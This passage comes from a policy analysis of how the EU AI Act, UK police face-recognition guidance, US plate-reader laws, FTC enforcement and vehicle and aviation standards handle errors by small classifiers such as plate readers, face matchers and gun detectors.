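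| Someone uses an adversarial patch or poisons the training data | The vendor must take measures against such attacks where appropriate (Article 15) |
| Reviewers follow the machine's answer | The people overseeing it must be able to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) |
| Buyers can't tell what an accuracy figure means | The instructions must state the accuracy and the measure used (Article 15) |

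The digital rights group Access Now notes that vendors must also have a quality management system and, before sale, put each product through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Organizations that use a high-risk system have duties too, including monitoring it.

The rules are strictest for face matching. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. The Act classes other systems that identify people from a distance as high-risk. Two trained people must separately confirm a match from one of these systems before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this disproportionate.

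The Act does less to prevent harm when the error occurs outside the classifier. The officials who reviewed the gun alert at Kenwood High School did what a human-oversight rule would require, and no duty in the table would clearly have stopped the principal from passing on the cancelled alert. An outdated list of stolen cars would also cause wrongful stops even if the plate reader met every accuracy requirement.

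### The duties start in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the resulting law took effect six days before that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for safety components of products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time.

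A vendor that sells at least one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling identical units without meeting them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For example, a police force could buy a face matcher in 2029 that doesn't meet the accuracy duty if the model first went on sale in 2027. A private company could use the same model indefinitely.

This grace period ends if the vendor significantly changes the system's design. It's unclear whether retraining a network on new images would count. The answer matters for safety because retraining can change how a classifier behaves at night or in fog without changing its ordinary test score.

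### Four systems put to the test

The table applies the Act to four systems, assuming each is used in the EU. The verdicts rely largely on the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, which may change. Only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

| System | Verdict | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Police plate reader | Outside | "vehicle-focused, not person-focused" |
| Seat-belt camera | Outside | "checking whether road safety rules are broken" |
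| School gun detector | Outside, unless it sends the police itself | "detection of objects" |
| Inspection drone, finding damage | Arguably covered | "directly protecting the physical integrity" |
| Inspection drone, avoiding obstacles | Outside the direct duties | "shall be taken into account" |

License plate readers do not perform biometric identification, which the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* describes as recognizing "human features" to establish who someone is. A plate is not a human feature, even though it often leads police to a particular person. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, an official guide with the Commission's examples, also lists plate readers among the police systems that are not generally high-risk. A reader that misread as many plates as Roseville's could therefore be sold in the EU without meeting the Act's accuracy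 duty.

The Commission does recognize a risk in later uses of the data, such as reconstructing a person's travels. If police used software to search stored plate reads for drivers with suspicious travel patterns, that could count as profiling, a listed use. A force that adapted its readers for this might also take on the vendor's duties. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, anyone who repurposes a system for a listed use legally becomes its provider. But the law would then cover the analysis of travel patterns, while the misreads that lead to stops at gunpoint come from the ordinary reader.

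The Commission's examples of road-safety cameras outside the list include those for phones and motorcycle helmets but not seat belts. Seat-belt cameras do the same job, so the same reasoning should apply to them. The Act also defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and some countries treat a missing seat belt as an administrative matter.

The critical infrastructure category includes road traffic, but it covers only safety components that directly protect the infrastructure. The draft guidelines exclude components designed only to prevent damage caused by third parties. Software that adjusts traffic lights can qualify, and so can a translation tool that helps a control center talk to drivers. A camera used to fine people for not wearing a seat belt probably can't, even though seat belts save lives.

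The school gun detector is not high-risk under the Act, even though it can bring armed police to a football practice. The Commission puts weapon detection outside the law enforcement category, and a school is not a police force. The Act's education category includes software that monitors students for prohibited behavior, but only "during tests", so it covers programs that look for cheating in exams but not the gun detector.

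A detector that sends the police automatically might be the exception. A lawyer could argue that it falls under Annex III, which includes systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritize calls. At Kenwood, people decided whether to call the police, so a similar arrangement in the EU would probably not be covered.

The same exclusion covers the detection of "suspicious parcels", so it would also cover the software that raised mostly false alerts about abandoned objects at the Paris Olympics. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a drone that police send to a crime scene to look for armed people is also excluded, unless it can recognize people by their bodies or faces.

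A drone that inspects power lines may carry one classifier to find damage and another to avoid hitting the cables, and the Act treats them differently.

The damage classifier could fall under critical infrastructure. The draft guidelines include systems that detect worn parts if people could get hurt when the parts aren't replaced. But they exclude software that predicts maintenance needs as one of several precautions, and heating-plant patrol robots that can only detect problems. The AI Act Service Desk also excludes a system that warns power grid operators of a likely outage, because it only gives them more information to act on. A drone that reports a cracked insulator to an engineer resembles both the included and the excluded systems.

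Whether the classifier counts as a safety component may depend on what else protects the power line. If the drone replaces human inspections, a missed crack could go unnoticed until the part fails, so the classifier looks like a safety component. The company could argue that the drone is only an extra precaution if engineers still inspect each tower every year. Under the definition the EU adopted in July 2026, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, or if its failure endangers people or property. The second condition could apply to a missed crack even if the vendor markets the drone as a way to save money.

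The power company must also be one that its government has formally identified as critical. Under the draft guidelines, a company doesn't have to tell its software vendor that it has been identified, so the public may have no way to find out whether the Act covers a particular drone. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway".

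A classifier that helps a delivery drone avoid overhead cables is a matter for aviation rules, because most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to drones as aircraft. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, but this is a weaker duty than applying them, so the amount of protection will depend on what those rules require.

### Military drones

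The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It therefore sets no accuracy requirement for a target classifier on an attack drone, even if an error could kill someone. If a police force later used the same classifier, the exclusion would end, but the Act's main duties would apply only if the system were on the high-risk list.

At a UN arms conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

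A legal text that required human control would still need to define control for cases where an operator has only about a second to judge the picture, and specify what a drone may do after it loses its radio link.

### Why laws on frontier models miss small classifiers

American legislators have focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

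A rough calculation shows how far below it a traffic camera's network falls. Suppose a large detector needs $3 \times 10^{11}$ operations to process one picture, and about three times as many to learn from it. If it trains on 120,000 pictures and goes through them 500 times, the total is

$$3 \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \times 120{,}000 \times 500 \approx 5 \times 10^{19}$$

This is about two million times less than the threshold. Even with a lower threshold, California's law would not cover such networks, because it also requires a model to be designed for general use, and a plate reader can only read plates.

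The harms these laws address are different too. California's law covers catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills or injures more than 50 people. Police holding a family at gunpoint because of a misread plate would fall far short of that definition, even if it happened every week. If a city used a frontier model to read its plates, the developer's duties would still concern catastrophic risks, not misreads.

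Computing power is a reasonable criterion for a law about catastrophes. Developers can measure it before they release a model, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, including of dangerous things. The danger of a small classifier depends mainly on how people use its output. A license plate reader takes the same computing power to train whether a parking garage or a police force uses it.

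The AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), it regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Like California's law, the rules for general-purpose models don't apply to a plate reader, but the rules for systems could if the EU added the reader's use to the list.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. They were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act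 would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. These proposals are aimed at the most advanced models, though a similar liability rule for classifiers might have helped the drivers whom police stopped after a misread.

### The case for general duties

Supporters of general rules can point out that a broad duty applies to failures nobody has thought of yet. A law written in 2015 for drones that follow people might have dealt with lost radio signals and flat batteries, but it would probably not have mentioned umbrellas printed with a pattern that makes a drone fly into them. A general duty to make systems resilient against manipulation covers that attack without an amendment.

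Narrow rules can also measure the wrong thing. The UK's standards for police plate readers require a fixed system to read 95 percent of captured plates correctly, which is easy to test. But in the invented city described earlier, where one car in 100,000 is wanted, a reader that met the standard with exactly 95 percent right would still give about three false alerts for every true one.

A single limit on false alerts would be no better. A law that required 90 percent precision from every classifier would ban Victoria's phone-detection cameras, whose false alerts do little harm because people check the pictures, but would allow a police system in which one armed stop in ten involved an innocent driver. Under a duty to be "appropriately" accurate, a regulator can demand greater accuracy from the police system than from the cameras.

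General laws also need updating. The EU rewrote the definition of a safety component before the high-risk duties had started, and added bans on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent. But the Commission can add some uses to the high-risk list without a new law, if they fall within one of the eight existing areas and are as risky as the uses already listed. Weapon detection by police could be a candidate, since law enforcement is one of those areas.

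### The case against "appropriate accuracy"

These duties are also hard to enforce because they are flexible. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify a number or a measure. If the Essex face matcher were sold in the EU, the vendor could state the 89 percent recognition rate from the laboratory's test in its instructions and describe the sunny conditions. A regulator who thought the Cambridge result of about half mattered more would have to argue that the system's accuracy was not "appropriate", with no standard in the article to cite.

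The Act requires vendors to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that the vendors set in advance. This gives regulators something definite to check, but a vendor can make the test easier to pass by setting a lower threshold.

Clarke (2022), in *Responsible application of artificial intelligence to surveillance*, judged the Commission's 2021 proposal so weak, and its exemptions so broad, that it would give the public no significant protection. He called it "window-dressing" for organizations that use AI. The final Act differs from that proposal, and its rules on face recognition are not trivial. But his complaint about broad exemptions still fits the plate reader, the seat-belt camera and the gun detector, because none of the Act's main duties apply to them.

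Clarke also warns that surveillance tends to reverse the burden of proof, so people have to show they are innocent. This happened to Alvi Choudhury, who offered British police proof of his work meetings after a false face match. He could not have learned from a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy how often the matcher was wrong about people like him, or what error rate he could object to.

Technical standards could make the duties more precise. A standard for face matchers could require vendors to report missed targets and false alerts separately, for each demographic group, at a stated watchlist size and in both sunshine and poor light. Regulators could then compare products and set different limits for different uses. This would answer much of the objection to the word "appropriate" while keeping the law general. The EU delayed the high-risk duties partly because such standards were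 late. Even when the standards are ready, no vendor will have to apply them to a plate reader or a gun detector unless the EU classifies those uses as high-risk.

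## Which other rules catch what AI laws miss?

Older, narrower rules cover some of these failures. An equality law has led British police to test their facial recognition systems for bias. A US consumer regulator has acted against a weapon-scanner company over its advertising, and some American rules require officers to check a license plate before stopping a car. But few of these rules require anyone to count errors or report them to outsiders.

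### How many false alerts may British police have?

The UK has no statute on police face recognition. According to POST, a mixture of common law, general legislation, codes of practice and police policies governs its use. The only numerical standard is in national guidance, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), which suggests that "in most scenarios" live systems should give a false alert for fewer than one in 1,000 people who walk past.

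That limit is loose because it divides false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera. In the year before its pause, Essex Police scanned about 2.59 million faces and recorded 350 correct alerts and four false ones. It could have recorded about 2,590 false alerts and stayed within the guidance, with a precision of only 12 percent.

An average can also hide a problem for one group. At one setting that the National Physical Laboratory tested, the Essex matcher was well within the limit overall but not for Black women.

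The guidance sets no minimum for the share of people on a watchlist that a system should find, so a system that misses half of them complies. It explains that police forces can measure that share by putting their own staff on a test watchlist. It also advises forces to measure accuracy on realistic data from their own operations instead of relying on US government tests.

The College of Policing tells forces that the length of the watchlist affects the number of false alerts less than the number of passers-by does. This advice looks wrong, because in the laboratory's calculation doubling either one doubles the false alerts.

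Forces report these figures to the senior officer responsible for the system, who also decides how many false alerts are acceptable.

### A duty to check for bias

Public bodies in Britain must consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages. In 2020, appeal judges ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using face recognition software it had not tested, the Law Gazette reported. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged the force's use of the software, including on two days in 2017 and 2018.

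The force lost because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased. The judges did not find that it was. The manufacturer had kept the details secret for commercial reasons, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not help the police, whose duty was "non-delegable".

The ruling gives forces a strong reason to commission tests. Essex Police told Biometric Update that it had ordered its two studies because of the equality duty, and it stopped its deployments after one study found a potential bias. But the Cambridge research began in January 2025, five months after the vans started scanning crowds. Computer Weekly reported that before the results came out, experts had called the force's equality assessment "incoherent" and criticized its reliance on tests of other forces' software.

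The duty requires police to give equality proper consideration, not to achieve equal error rates. Police chiefs already knew about the bias when they raised the threshold for the national database search and then lowered it again. A court could have examined whether they had weighed it properly, but only if somebody sued, and the public didn't yet know about the test or the decision.

Even when a case arises from a false match, the court may decide little about accuracy. In February 2024, a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy on live face recognition.

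The claimants lost in April 2026. According to the summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the only question was whether the policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The judges found that it did not, because it allows deployment only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. They excluded expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness as irrelevant to that question. The court did not rule on whether the force had breached its equality duty, because the claimants had not argued that it had.

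The judgment also covers only the September 2024 policy, which dates from seven months after officers stopped Thompson. It makes the Metropolitan Police's deployment rules more secure, but it is not evidence that the matcher works well.

### The regulator found out last

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which covers any system that processes personal data. It audited Essex Police in November 2025, with the force's consent (ICO, *Essex Police*, 2026). It rated data protection "reasonable" for the force's live face recognition and "high" for its retrospective searches.

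Essex had already stopped its vans, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) acknowledges, and the audit did not uncover the bias in the live system. The auditors told the force to reduce the risks before it started again.

The "high" rating also did not mean that the retrospective matcher was fair. All UK forces can search the Police National Database, and the ICO learned only in late November that the database's matcher was biased, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The laboratory had delivered its final report in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament. The ICO learned of the bias about 14 months after police chiefs did, despite what it called "regular engagement" with them and the Home Office.

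The ICO called this disappointing and asked for urgent clarification, but did not accuse anyone of breaking a duty to report. The gap is that police can discover that a matcher is many times more likely to wrongly match people from one group than another, and discuss it with ministers, while the regulator finds out only when the public does.

Elected police and crime commissioners, who hold local forces to account, were angrier. Several of them complained in a statement, APCC (2025), that officials had not told affected communities or the main oversight bodies. They accepted that nobody had evidence of harm in an individual case, but attributed this to luck. The government has since asked police inspectors to look for people the bias affected.

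By August 2026 the ICO had audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, which the forces all accepted at least in part (Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). The recommendations included checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias. Essex's own advisers, the Data Ethics Committee (2025), had also recommended a similar measure, a plan for regular local testing, and suggested that the force bring the Cambridge and laboratory teams together to work out why their results differed.

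### What the British government plans

On November 4, 2026, the government promised a law on police use of face recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, a legal code of practice for police, and a new watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the watchdog will take over the work of several oversight bodies and have the power to enforce standards.

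Requiring independent tests would make the lesson of the Bridges case an explicit rule. An enforcement power would also allow action on a false match without waiting for someone willing to bring a claim.

None of this is law yet. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras, welcomed the plans but listed what they leave open, including who will judge whether a given system works well enough and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). A week after his statement, members of Parliament opened an inquiry into police technology, including how forces adopt it (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)).

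The replacement for the biased national matcher is late too. The government now expects police to begin using it in 2027.

### Must an American officer read the plate?

Virginia's 2025 law on plate readers bars police from stopping a car on an alert alone. An officer must first confirm that the plate or the car's other features match the database entry, or have independent grounds for suspicion. The officer in Toledo who stopped a red Dodge over a stolen tan Chevrolet would not have met this requirement.

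In California, a court ruling gives drivers some of the same protection. San Francisco police held a driver named Denise Green at gunpoint in 2009 after a plate reader misread one digit of her plate and nobody checked the result. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unconstitutional. Drivers can use that ruling to sue, but only after a stop has happened.

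California's plate-reader statute is vaguer. It requires each police department to publish a policy describing how it will keep its data accurate and correct errors, but doesn't specify what the measures must be. People can sue if a violation harms them. Roseville's department chose its six steps itself, and they are stricter than anything in the statute.

Checking the plate won't reveal that an entry is out of date, so officers have to ask the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. The FBI's rules for its national crime database require this before police seize a car or arrest somebody, but not before they pull the car over. Police in Roseville ask before the stop, but where officers wait until afterwards, they can draw their guns on a driver whose own recovered car is still on the list.

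Expiry dates, like the one Los Angeles sets for its officers' own entries, would also help. If the expiry is short, though, a car that is still missing drops off the list unless somebody renews the entry.

Many state laws set deadlines for deleting plate reads. New Hampshire, for example, makes police delete most of them within three minutes. This protects the privacy of drivers nobody is looking for, but it does not remove any car from the list of stolen cars, and it destroys most of the evidence an auditor would need to count misreads.

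These rules are weakest on publication. Minnesota requires police to log how many plates they read and how many match a list, and to have an independent audit every two years. Those counts would have supplied the total number of reads missing from Roseville's figures, but they don't show how many matches were wrong. Oak Park, Illinois, published its mistaken stops and Roseville counted its misreads, but no state law required them to, and a department can avoid embarrassing disclosures by not counting its errors.

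### When a vendor promises too much

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, accused Evolv of deceiving schools and other customers about its weapon scanners. Evolv had advertised that the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The commission alleged that the scanners had flagged laptops and water bottles and had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing.

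Evolv's settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect and how often they give false alarms. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but it did not require Evolv to make the scanners more accurate.

One advantage of this kind of rule for classifiers is that it needs no definition of AI or list of high-risk uses, so it applies to a gun detector or a plate reader as easily as to a diet pill. If a company advertises 99 percent accuracy, the regulator can ask for the tests that support the claim.

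However, a vendor deceives nobody if it admits that its detector is poor, and the regulator has little to check if the vendor publishes no figures. The commission can also act against businesses that use a classifier carelessly. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. It had alleged that the company failed to test the system's accuracy and wrongly accused customers of shoplifting. But the commission regulates businesses, so it would not discipline a police department for the same conduct.

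### Stated conditions for drones and cars

Aviation regulators start differently, by asking in what conditions a system is supposed to work. In its guidance on machine learning, which it expanded in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define those conditions, such as ranges of height, light and weather. Developers must then show that their training and test data cover them. This directly addresses distribution shift, because a runway detector tested only on clear days could be approved only for clear days.

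Showing that failures are very rare takes a lot of evidence. To show fewer than one failure per million flights, a developer needs about three million flights without a failure, by the calculation applied earlier to Roseville's misreads. Amazon would take 500 days to fly that many at its current pace, and a software update partway through would cast doubt on whether the earlier flights still count. Developers therefore have to rely partly on simulation and on tests of the worst conditions.

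A list of conditions also helps only if it includes the hazard. "Daylight, no rain" would not have shown whether Amazon's drones could detect a thin cable over a customer's yard. The list would need an entry for overhead cables, with a minimum thickness and the distance at which the drone must detect them.

Carmakers have a similar standard, ISO 21448. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in glare. Manufacturers are supposed to identify the situations that trigger such errors and search for ones they haven't thought of. Deliberate attacks fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

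Neither standard is itself a law. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, which don't test whether a dashboard shows the right road sign. Regulators can write specific tests into federal standards, as in the 2024 rule on automatic braking, which describes tests with pedestrian dummies in daylight and in darkness.

### Five failures and the rules that reach them

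The table takes five failures from earlier sections and asks which existing rule would have made someone find or prevent each one.

| Failure | Closest rule | Who enforces it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roseville's misreads | The department's own plate check, backed by the court ruling on unchecked alerts | The department, or a court if a driver sues | Nobody has to count or publish misreads |
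| Stale entries in Los Angeles | Confirmation with the agency that listed the car | Police agencies and the database's auditors | Officers can stop the driver before they get an answer |
| Threshold for the Police National Database | Equality duty | A court, if someone brings a case | No maximum error rate, and the threshold is secret |
| Missed cancellation at Kenwood High School | The school district's alert procedure | The district, with a state inspector general investigating afterwards | No link between a cancelled alert and police dispatch |
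| Stickers that hide road signs | Laws against tampering with signs, and car cybersecurity standards | Police, and vehicle regulators where such standards are compulsory | No required test against printed patterns |

The other rules cover the Kenwood case least well. Consumer law could apply to the vendor if it had exaggerated how well its software recognizes guns, but the decisive failure was that a principal hadn't seen a message. Only a rule about emergency calls, like the dispatcher check that the students' lawyers want, would address that.

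The sign attacks are the least urgent of the five. They rarely worked on ordinary cars, and requiring every manufacturer to pass a test would cost a lot for a threat that has so far come from researchers. The missing rule for plate readers would add little work, because police already look at the picture after an alert and would only have to record what they saw.

### What specific rules cost

These other rules work slowly. The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020, and six years later the government is still preparing its bill. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were already using live face recognition, and the Home Office had announced an increase from 10 camera vans to 50 before its consultation on the law closed.

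Specific rules also accumulate. The Home Office concedes that an ordinary person would have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and a set of local police documents to understand why a camera is scanning faces on their high street. Webster has seen police forces use the cameras in different ways. In the United States, the check an officer must make can differ by state.

A single watchdog should reduce the confusion, but overlapping laws can catch problems that one law misses. Data protection audits did not reveal the bias in either of the matchers described here, while the equality duty led Essex to order tests that did. The ICO wants any new law to build on data protection law, not replace it. A regulator can be expected to defend its own remit, but this history gives the ICO's argument some support.

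Numerical limits in rules become outdated as surveillance grows. The limit of one false alert in 1,000 passers-by dates from 2022. For the 3.5 million faces that the Metropolitan Police scanned in 2025, it would allow about 3,500 false alerts, or nearly ten a day. Webster expects face recognition to spread to existing camera networks, officers' body cameras and drones, where the same limit would allow far more false alerts.

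A duty to test each system on its own cameras and publish the errors would go out of date more slowly, because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold or product. Testing would cost money every year. The Cambridge team hired 188 actors, which a small force might struggle to do, but it could start by putting its own staff on a test watchlist, as the national guidance has recommended since 2022.
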